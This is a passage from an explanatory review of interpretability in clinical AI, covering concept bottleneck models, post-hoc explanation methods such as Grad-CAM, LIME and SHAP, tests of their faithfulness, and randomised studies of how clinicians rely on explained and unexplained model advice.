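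Concept models can also fail in a less visible way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes concept leakage, in which the score for a named finding comes to carry information about something else. Suppose a model scores "irregular border" at 0.9 for older patients and 0.8 for younger ones whose borders look the same. A doctor would read both scores as "irregular", but the final step can use the difference to give older patients a higher risk, although age is not on the list of findings. If the doctor then corrects both scores to 1, the information about age is lost and the prediction might get worse, even though the correction was right.

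Leakage happens because training rewards accurate diagnoses, and the extra information makes them more accurate. Developers can reduce it by training the two stages separately, as Barnett and colleagues did with IAIA-BL so that the cancer labels could not influence the margin scores. Training then no longer rewards leakage, but a margin score is still a continuous number from a deep network and could reflect other features by accident. Rounding each finding to "yes" or "no" would prevent most leakage, but would probably reduce accuracy somewhat further.

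These designs still have some value. A radiologist can reject AsymMirai's score because the red box sits on an implant, and can be sure that the box marks where the score came from. With Grad-CAM, the radiologist can't be sure of that. But the interpretable designs guarantee it only for the last part of the computation, so they need the same external validation as a black box.

### Do clinical language models have a readable substitute?

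Language models are even harder to make interpretable. A network that reads mammograms produces one number, while a language model that drafts a discharge letter chooses hundreds of words, each depending on the patient's notes and every word so far. No fixed list of findings would cover everything a doctor might ask. Some of these models write out their reasoning before answering, but that reasoning is more text from the same network and may not match the computation behind the answer.

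No inherently interpretable model has a comparable scope. Gao and colleagues reviewed attempts to build interpretable language models and found that researchers had tested most of them only at small or moderate scale. Some designs force most connections to zero, leaving small circuits that people can trace, but these networks run inefficiently on current hardware and are hard to scale up. Other designs divide the network into many specialised parts, or build each word's meaning from a fixed set of senses.

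The nearest thing to a substitute is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The company Guide Labs announced it in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) as the first model that could trace any word it generates to its input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. Madsen and colleagues at the company published the technical details in August.

Steerling is a concept bottleneck on a very large scale. An automated system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. For each word, an ordinary transformer produces a long list of numbers, and a concept layer splits this list into three parts that add up to the original:

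score for a word = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The split is exact, so anyone can see how much each concept contributed to the choice of a word. It uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time. Users can also change the text by turning a concept up or down, without retraining the model.

This is an advance on explaining a language model afterwards, but it leaves out most of what a doctor would want to know. The transformer that determines which concepts are active is as opaque as any other. The concepts mostly describe what a passage is about. If Steerling recommended 10 mg of a drug, the display might show that concepts for heart disease and dosage had contributed, but they would have contributed even if the right dose were 1 mg. The unnamed concepts have no agreed meaning. The software links an answer to training data by looking for similar passages, and Madsen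 and colleagues say that this does not establish what caused the answer.

Steerling is also much less capable than ordinary models of its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, it scored 44.6%, compared with 68.4% for Meta's LLaMA3 8B. Its average over six tests was 33.6%, against 55.4%. Part of the gap arose because Guide Labs used much less computing power for training than the makers of the rival models. When Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer on equal computing power, the layer reduced performance slightly, and the loss did not grow as the models got larger. If that holds at greater scale, this kind of readability could reduce performance only modestly. Someone would still have to pay for a much larger training run to find out, and then test the result on clinical work.

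Another approach is to keep the black box unchanged and try to interpret its internal numbers. Individual neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite these numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then look at the images that activate each feature most strongly and name it, often with a language model's help. So far, most medical results come from foundation models for images, large networks that developers adapt to many tasks.

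Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, applied the method to MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and their written reports. By their measures, the new features were easier to interpret than MedCLIP's own, and each was more likely to respond to only one thing. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, recovered up to 87.8% of a model's performance on downstream tasks using only ten features.

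Ten features are few enough for a doctor to read, so this could become a way to build concept models without labelling every image by hand. But 87.8% was the best case, and losing an eighth of a model's performance would be a serious loss in diagnosis. Features may also be mislabelled, so one named "fluid around the lung" might really respond to a chest drain. Gao and colleagues add that a sparse autoencoder only approximates the original network, so the cause of an unusual mistake could lie in what the autoencoder left out. For now the method looks more useful to developers searching for shortcuts than to a doctor deciding about one patient.

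A hospital may not need an interpretable language model for a narrow task. A language model could go through the notes of a patient with pneumonia, fill in the five criteria for CURB65 and quote the sentence that supports each one. Doctors could then see exactly how those criteria produce the score. Nobody could follow how the language model picked out "confused since this morning", but a doctor could check the quotation against the notes in a few seconds. This approach fails for an open question, such as what could be causing a patient's symptoms, because nobody can list the criteria in advance.

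## Whether explanations added afterwards are true to the model

Rudin argues that no readable explanation can completely match a black box, but how close the usual post-hoc methods come depends on what each one calculates.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient. If S is a network's score for pneumonia and x is the X-ray, the map shows ∂S/∂x for every pixel, which is how fast the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. For a model as simple as S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradients are 3 and 0.5, and they describe the model completely.

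A deep network is nonlinear, so its gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose an X-ray has two cloudy patches, either of which is enough to push the score to its maximum. Dimming one patch slightly doesn't change the score, so both patches have a gradient of zero, even though removing both would remove the diagnosis. A variant called Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one.

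Grad-CAM, the most common method in radiology, measures gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define it in two steps:

αk = average of ∂y/∂Ak over all cells of the grid

map = ReLU(Σ αk Ak)

Here y is the score for the disease, and Ak is a grid that records how strongly the layer detects pattern k in each part of the image. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose two patterns have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their strengths are 4 and 1 gets 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 and shows up brightly. A cell where they are 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, which becomes zero. The map therefore leaves out evidence against the disease. It is also coarse, often 14 × 14 cells stretched over the image.

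Some networks finish by averaging each grid and adding up the weighted averages. Selvaraju and colleagues show that, in these networks, the Grad-CAM map before ReLU is an exact breakdown of the score by location. Grad-CAM is then faithful by construction to the last step of the computation, but it doesn't show what the patterns are or which pixels produced them.

### LIME

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour on similar inputs. For an X-ray, the software works as follows:

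1. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies, greys out random patches in each, and runs the network on all of them.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches remain, using only a few patches.

The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

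where f is the black box, Ω is a penalty for complexity, and L is the mismatch between the two models near the patient x:

L = Σ πx(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]², with πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Each z is an altered copy, z′ lists the patches that copy kept, and D is the copy's distance from the original. Someone has to choose σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A copy at a distance of 1 has a weight of 0.02 if σ is 0.5, but 0.78 if σ is 2. Two hospitals that choose different values of σ could therefore get different explanations of the same prediction by the same network.

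Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. If the black box is highly non-linear even for cases very similar to the patient's, no linear model will fit it well, though LIME can measure how poor the fit is. Highlighting patches of an image also cannot explain some behaviour. Their example is a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". In medicine, a network might recognise a scanner by the overall contrast of its images, which a list of patches could not show.

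### SHAP

To divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs, SHAP borrows a formula from game theory, where the problem is how to share winnings among players who contributed jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give input i the credit

φi = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i. v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The result is the average change in the prediction when input i is added, across every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

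With two inputs there are only two orders. Suppose a model predicts death from pneumonia, and the patient is old and has low blood pressure:

| Known facts | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Age | 14% |
| Blood pressure | 20% |
| Both | 40% |

If age comes first, it adds 4 percentage points and blood pressure then adds 26. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 10 and age then adds 20. Averaging over the two orders credits age with (4 + 20) / 2 = 12 points and blood pressure with (26 + 10) / 2 = 18. The credits add up to 30, the difference between the average patient's 10% and this patient's 40%.

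These numbers are correct but easy to misread. If the patient's blood pressure were ordinary, the prediction would fall by 26 points, to the value in the row with age alone. A doctor might expect it to fall by only 18, the SHAP value for blood pressure. The two figures differ because 16 points of the risk arise only when both factors are present, and SHAP splits those points equally between them.

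Lundberg and Lee prove that only this formula meets three reasonable conditions, such as that the credits must add up to the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof leaves open how to calculate v, and that this choice matters. Suppose a model uses urea and ignores creatinine, but the two rise and fall together in patients. High urea raises a patient's predicted risk from 10% to 30%. When only creatinine is known, the software has to fill in the missing urea value:

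- If it takes urea from random patients, creatinine on its own leaves the risk at 10%. Urea gets all 20 points.
- If it takes urea from patients with the same creatinine, their urea is high too, and creatinine on its own already raises the risk to 30%. Each input gets 10 points, although the model never uses creatinine.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP as replacing withheld inputs with values that fit the patient's other inputs. As a shortcut, they suggest choosing the replacements without regard to the other inputs, which is exact only if the inputs are independent. The shortcut describes the model's formula better, but it runs the model on patients who are very unlikely to exist, such as those with high creatinine and normal urea. A dishonest developer could exploit this by making a biased model behave well on unrealistic patients. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* therefore repeats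 the advice to keep such patients out of the calculation.

The number of sets also doubles with each added input. Forty inputs produce more than a trillion sets, so for most models the software samples some of them and estimates the rest.

### Testing an explanation without an answer key

According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, a faithful map should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Nobody knows which regions those are for a real network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly.

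One test is to damage the network and see whether the saliency map changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which left no real relationship to learn. A map that stays the same in these tests can't be explaining what the network learned. They point out that if an explanation stays the same when diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans, it has explained nothing about the link between scan and diagnosis.

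Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, which produces crisp and attractive maps, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that outlines shapes. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values changed almost immediately, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of the network had become random, so someone judging by eye might have accepted the map.

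*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation marked the right object and passed. The 2018 failures are therefore weaker evidence against particular methods than they first appeared. Passing also doesn't show that a map is accurate, since a map can depend on the model's weights and still be badly wrong.

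A more direct test removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. But an X-ray with black holes in it resembles nothing in the training data, so the score might fall for that reason alone. Newer versions of the test fill the holes with values estimated from neighbouring pixels. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, applied one of these versions to three networks that classify lesions on mammograms. In 94% to 99% of images, removing the most salient pixels first lowered the score more than removing the least salient first, so the maps did contain real information about the networks. However, a map could pass this test by being right about the most and least salient pixels, even if it was wrong about many of the others.

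### Whether maps find the disease

Harvard Medical School's warning about heat maps was based on research into whether the maps mark the disease on chest X-rays. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists did the same task to show how well people agree. The researchers counted a hit when the brightest point of a map, or the point a radiologist chose, fell inside the original outline.

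Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was significantly lower than the radiologists' on seven of the ten findings and higher on none. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, its hit rate was 66% below the radiologists'.

The most puzzling result is for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected them with an AUC of 0.97, yet the map's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. The map's coarse grid might have missed a thin tube that the network used, or the network might have relied on something that tends to accompany tubes. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether a miss comes from the map or the model.

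Jaheen's study of 1,345 mammogram images that showed cancer partly separates the two. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of images of less dense breasts, but in only 44% of images of dense breasts, where cancers are harder to see. Adjusting for differences such as the type of lesion removed about half of this gap, and the rest could be chance. Jaheen also filled in each lesion with surrounding tissue and compared the fall in the score with the effect of filling in other places. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, so some of the poor maps may have correctly shown that a network was using something else.

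### Whether maps expose wrong predictions

A doctor with a heat map mostly wants to know whether to believe the prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heat maps can help with this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then ran them on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the findings it flagged were wrong, so a good warning of errors would have been valuable.

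For each decision, the researchers measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest rather than the corners or background. They compared this with the network's margin, the distance between its score and the cut-off. For the more conventional of the two networks, the table gives the chance that each measure ranked a correct flag above a wrong one.

| Hospital | Map's concentration on the chest | Network's margin |
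|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At the two American hospitals, the map was no better than chance at telling false flags from true ones. It helped in Hanoi, but the margin helped more. Keeping the half of the Hanoi flags with the largest margins lowered the share that were false from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half chosen by the map lowered it to 50%.

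Chapagai and colleagues used NIH patients to fit a warning score that combined the margin with the map, but adding the map did not meaningfully raise the score's AUC at any hospital. In Hanoi it made the warnings slightly worse. At NIH, once the margin was taken into account, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors. In Hanoi they were associated with fewer, so the map shifted the combined score in the wrong direction there. A radiologist who learned which maps to trust at one hospital might have to relearn this at another.

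The measure is crude because it would count a map that highlighted the wrong lung as concentrated on the chest, while a radiologist could notice the mistake. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using the measure as an automatic alarm, but weaker evidence about what an expert could see. The maps did contain the kind of mistake an expert might catch, since the best Grad-CAM results at Stanford put the brightest point on the finding 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

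Different methods also disagreed about the same predictions. For the more conventional network, LIME's concentration scores were only weakly related to those of Grad-CAM and SHAP. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns doctors who see two conflicting maps against believing the one that seems more sensible, because this defeats the purpose of checking. It recommends looking at the validation data and reporting the conflict to the vendor.

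### A faithful explanation can still mislead

Even a correct account of a model can give a doctor the wrong idea about the disease. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, demonstrated this with simulated patients, because in a simulation the researchers decide what causes what. They built in these relationships:

- Smoking causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease.
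- Age causes kidney disease. Age and kidney disease both make a hospital stay more likely.
- Diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin. Insulin has no effect on the kidneys.

They then trained a black-box model, made of boosted decision trees, on 20,000 simulated hospital patients. It predicted kidney disease from smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin, but its inputs did not include whether a patient had diabetes. On 100,000 new patients, it had an AUC of 0.80 and was well calibrated, which made it a good model by the usual standards.

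SHAP ranked insulin as the most important input and smoking as the least. An insulin prescription raised the predicted risk. Older age lowered it, although Carriero and colleagues had made age a cause of the disease.

None of this was a mistake by SHAP. Insulin really did help the model, because it revealed who had diabetes. Smoking added little once the model had the patient's blood pressure. The effect of age reversed because everyone in the data was in hospital, and some invented numbers make this easier to see:

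| | 10,000 younger people | 10,000 older people |
|---|---|---|
| Have kidney disease | 200 (2%) | 400 (4%) |
| In hospital with kidney disease | 100 | 200 |
| In hospital for other reasons | 98 | 960 |
| Share of hospital patients with kidney disease | 51% | 17% |

Older people are twice as likely to have kidney disease, but they also go into hospital for many other reasons. Among hospital patients, older people are therefore less likely than younger people to have the disease. A model for use in a hospital should lower its estimate of the risk for older patients, and a faithful explanation should show that it does.

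An explanation becomes dangerous when somebody acts on it. A doctor who stopped a patient's insulin to lower the predicted risk would not help the kidneys and could seriously harm the patient. A reviewer might also reject a sound model because its treatment of age looked absurd. That is a problem for Gastounioti and Kontos's hope that explanations would help confirm causal relationships, and for anyone who uses plausibility to judge whether a model works.

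Carriero and colleagues emphasise that a transparent model would mislead in the same way. Anyone could read a points score fitted to these patients, but it would still add points for insulin and subtract them for age. Statisticians already warn against reading every weight in a regression as a cause. With an interpretable model, readers can know what the model does but still not know why the pattern exists. The simulation therefore supports neither side of the dispute over black boxes. Because its designers chose the relationships, it shows that such reversals can happen but not how often.

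### The critics and their opponents

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued against post-hoc explanations in medicine, writing in *The Lancet Digital Health* of the "false hope" of current methods. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* summarises their view as being that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour, but not decide about an individual patient, where the doctor has only intuition to judge whether the explanation makes sense. Hatherley and colleagues also credit them with the point that knowing how a model reached its answer is different from having a good reason to accept it.

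Boris Babic and colleagues argued in *Science* that the benefits of explaining a black box afterwards are "fool's gold". HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports their reasons. Such a rationalisation gives people "the false impression that we understand it better", which they call ersatz understanding. Explanations can also change when a few pixels in an image change. Explaining one black box does little for accountability if a product contains several, because an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each.

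The evidence supports much of the critics' case. Researchers have altered saliency maps by changing images too slightly for people to see, though they designed those changes to have this effect, so ordinary noise may do less. Grad-CAM's maps change when the network's weights do, and the pixels it ranks highest usually affect the score more than those it ranks lowest. The strongest version of the case, as Hatherley and colleagues describe it, therefore goes too far in holding that any match between an explanation and the model is a matter of chance.

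Babic and colleagues also proposed going further than Rudin's stronger rule. When a model helps decide who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure.

*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, a journal article from December 2025, responds to critics of these explanations. It agrees that the methods can fail and that people misuse them, but argues that the remedy is training, since researchers also misuse p-values and nobody concludes that science should give up significance tests. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a p-value has an exact definition that lets a trained reader recognise misuse, while no training lets a radiologist tell from a heat map whether it is faithful to the model.

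The paper argues more convincingly that the problem with explanations for individual patients applies mainly to images. When a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the network has recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. SHAP highlights named variables, such as a patient's glucose, so the doctor at least understands what has been highlighted. The paper also suggests using explanations to discard implausible models before an expensive trial. That could save money, but the simulation by Carriero and colleagues is a reason to investigate an odd pattern before discarding the model.

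Hatherley and colleagues also defend post-hoc explanations, without claiming that they are faithful. Besides the comparison with human experts, they rely on studies in which explanations helped people work with a model. In one, radiologists assisted by AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than without. They would also combine explanations with information about how reliable the system is, who designed it and what its developers did to avoid bias. This is sensible, but much of the justification for a decision would then come from the test results rather than the explanation.

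### Reasoning that language models write out

The reasoning that language models write out before answering raises the same question of faithfulness. It reads like a doctor's notes, so it is more persuasive than a heat map. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a correct answer can come with complete reasoning that did not produce it, so faithfulness has to be tested separately.

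The usual test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In a study described in the same review, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) deleted individual steps from models' reasoning on medical questions. Only about 10% of the steps made a difference by themselves. Deleting a step improved the prediction about as often as it harmed it, as we would expect if the model had often reached an answer first and then generated reasoning to justify it.

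The 10% figure may understate how much the reasoning mattered. If a model lists fever, cough and crackles in the lungs as signs of pneumonia, deleting any one of them may leave the answer unchanged, even though the answer depended on the three together. The study was also small and used only multiple-choice questions, which are easier to answer by recall than real patients' problems.

Other tests can err in the opposite direction. Researchers sometimes replace part of a model's reasoning with a false statement, such as that the left lung is clear, and count a changed answer as a sign that the model relies on its reasoning. But language models tend to defer to whatever text they are given. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes this deference as a dominant problem in tests of medical models that read images as well as text. Such a model might change its answer to fit the false statement,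 as it would for a mistaken user, even if its own reasoning had played no part in the original answer.

Researchers still disagree about whether these texts count as explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) is sceptical, but cites a rebuttal arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning every hint that influenced the answer. Changing the network's internal numbers while it reasons would provide more direct evidence, but the review of clinical reasoning found no medical study that had done this.

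A model's written reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its advice. If a model advises against a drug because the patient's potassium is 6.1, a doctor can look up the potassium and decide whether the argument is sound. If it is, the doctor has a good reason to act on it. But the doctor can't use it to predict how the model will treat the next patient, and may not notice a fact that the model left out.

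### Finding faults and justifying decisions

Even a rough explanation can help developers find faults, as the example of the 100 networks suggested. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a non-medical classifier that sorted messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test score did not expose the problem because the test messages came from the same collection as the training messages.

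A medical model can go wrong in the same way if, for instance, patients' ID numbers happen to correlate with their diagnoses. If an ID number keeps appearing near the top of the list, the developer can delete it and retrain the model.

SHAP would similarly have helped the developers of the simulated kidney model. It correctly showed that the model depended on insulin prescriptions, so they could have predicted problems at a hospital with different prescribing habits and added diabetes to the inputs.

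Explanations added afterwards work best for finding a model's shortcuts when people know roughly what to look for. Hatherley and colleagues cite later research by Adebayo's group, which found that explanations may fail to reveal shortcuts that nobody already suspects.

Hospitals could also monitor explanations across many cases. In the chest X-ray study, maps for five of six findings became less concentrated on the chest when the more conventional network was moved from NIH X-rays to Stanford ones. A sudden change of this kind could alert a hospital to a new scanner or a different mix of patients. It would not show whether the predictions had become worse, so someone would have to check the predictions against confirmed diagnoses.

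To justify a decision about one patient, a doctor would need to know much more, both that the explanation is faithful to the model for that patient and that the reason it gives is medically sound. Doctors usually can't establish that the explanation is faithful. For doubts about a particular X-ray, the network's margin was a better guide than the map, but still a weak one.

An explanation can still give a doctor reason to question a prediction, particularly when the inputs come from a patient's record. If SHAP attributes 8 points of a woman's risk to insulin, and she has never taken it, the doctor has found an error in the record and can correct it.

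## How clinicians act on opaque and explained advice

Hospitals that use diagnostic models usually leave the diagnosis to a doctor, who may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. The model's accuracy therefore only partly determines how often patients are diagnosed correctly. Advocates of interpretable models and advocates of explained black boxes both expect doctors to use advice better when they can see the reasons for it. Researchers have tested that expectation on hundreds of clinicians, but mostly with explanations that were added to a black box or written by the researchers.

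### How to measure reliance

In the most informative experiments, a doctor makes a diagnosis, sees the model's advice, and then makes a second diagnosis. The table gives invented results for one doctor and 1,000 scans.

| Doctor's first answer | Model's advice | Scans | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 660 | 660 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 90 | 54 | 36 |
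| Wrong | Right | 190 | 95 | 95 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The second row shows over-reliance, where the doctor abandoned a right answer for the model's wrong one in 36 of 90 cases (40%). The third row shows under-reliance, where the doctor stuck to a wrong answer despite good advice in 95 of 190 cases (50%).

The doctor alone was right 750 times, the model alone 850 times, and the two together 809 times. The advice helped the doctor, but patients would have done better if the model had decided every case. The doctor made 36 mistakes of one kind and 95 of another, and the pair would beat the model only if that total fell from 131 to below 90.

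Many experiments don't record clinicians' answers before showing them advice, and instead compare average accuracy with and without it. This comparison can still reveal over-reliance if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the study included only cases with correct advice, so a clinician who accepted any advice that came with an explanation would have scored perfectly.

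### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

The largest test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model is a randomised experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

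All participants first assessed two patients without AI, with an accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six patients with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps as well and 231 to see only the predictions. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

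| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they might have helped somewhat or reduced accuracy slightly. Even at the upper end of that interval, clinicians would still have been about 4 points less accurate than with no AI.

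On these figures, the harm from a biased prediction for one patient cancels out the benefit of standard predictions for about four. With heat maps, it cancels out the benefit for about two. That would be a real improvement if it held up, but the differences it depends on are small enough to be chance.

The maps failed even though they showed signs of the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and whose maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To detect the bias, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, remember that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia, and work out that the model was probably guessing from age. Few seem to have done so, and a map that highlights a fault doesn't help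 a clinician who doesn't recognise it.

This counts against Gastounioti and Kontos's hope that explanations would expose bias, at least when a busy generalist is reading them. Radiologists might have spotted the bones more often. The participants were also answering an online survey and could not re-examine a patient or order further tests, so the size of the loss may be different on a ward.

### Boxes and comparison images

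The form of an explanation also affects how doctors use it. In 2022, 220 American physicians, most of them still in training, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Of these physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's own, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation.

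| | Box on the X-ray | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

Boxes made physicians better at using good advice. The small difference for wrong advice could easily be due to chance, especially since there was much less wrong advice to analyse.

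Wrong advice sharply reduced diagnostic accuracy with either type of explanation. One X-ray showed a collapsed right lung. When the AI correctly identified it, 153 of 158 physicians got the diagnosis right, compared with 15 of 57 when the AI called it pneumonia. The advice each physician saw was assigned at random, so it must account for nearly all of that difference.

The researchers also combined speed and agreement into one measure, which is high when a physician quickly adopts the AI's answer. Boxes raised this measure whether the advice was right or wrong. The most likely explanation is that a box saves effort by showing the physician where to look, and the physician often finds something there that fits the diagnosis. The physicians seemed unaware of this influence, since they rated the two types of explanation about equally useful.

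This experiment is relevant to the case for interpretable models because its comparison images resemble what a prototype network displays. Physicians who saw them were slower to agree with the AI, but the experiment detected no improvement in their ability to catch its mistakes. A real prototype network might do better, since it can also point to the part of the image that matched. Because every physician saw some explanation, the results can't show whether either kind was better than a prediction alone.

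### What explanations add to a prediction

Other experiments do include a group who see the same prediction without an explanation. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, counted 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and a small study can easily miss a real effect, but it does rule out that explanations reliably help.

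The best result for explanations comes from a heat-map experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, Julian Senoner and colleagues' *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, with either a black box or the same kind of help plus heat maps. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% with the black box and 83.8% with heat maps, a difference of 4.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms.

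A heat map suits this task because a radiologist can look at the bright spot and see whether it contains a lesion or something else, such as the shadow of a rib. The map only has to show the radiologist where to look, so it doesn't need to fully explain how the network works. This approach would not work for a prediction such as five-year cancer risk, where there may be nothing visible to check.

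An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons was less encouraging. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, they read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with predictions, then with predictions and saliency maps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with predictions and to 88.5% when maps were added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The maps always came last, so practice would, if anything, have made them look more helpful than they were. The same review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

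### The EEG reader study

All of these experiments concern explanations attached to a prediction. The most relevant evidence for inherently interpretable models is a reader study of the EEG network mentioned earlier. Alina Barnett, who also led the work on IAIA-BL, developed the network with a group that again included Rudin. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes both the network and the study, which *NEJM AI* published in 2024.

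The model sorts 50-second recordings from intensive care patients into six classes. One is seizures. Four are repeating patterns that can also harm the brain: periodic discharges or rhythmic slow waves, each on one side of the brain or both. The last class is everything else. Experts find this sorting hard. On average, pairs of the 124 people who labelled the data agreed on only 52% of recordings, so the researchers took the majority vote as the right answer.

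Like IAIA-BL, the model scores a new case by its similarity to prototypes, here 45 real recordings that at least 20 experts had labelled. It represents each recording as a list of 1,275 numbers and calculates:

similarity = 64 × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space. The similarity is 64 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each prototype then adds to the score of its own class and subtracts from the others, in proportion to its similarity. Fifteen of the prototypes belong to two classes, because many recordings fall between classes, such as seizure and periodic discharges. Finally, the model converts the six scores into probabilities.

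The interpretable model's average AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for SPaRCNet, the leading black box for the task. It would be safer to call the two about equal, though Barnett and colleagues present this as a clear win for the interpretable model. That model took its early layers from SPaRCNet and combined five 10-second stretches of each recording, while SPaRCNet was designed for one, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. Recordings from the same patient also resemble each other. When the researchers allowed for this by resampling whole patients, the interpretable model had the higher average AUC in only 77% of the resamples.

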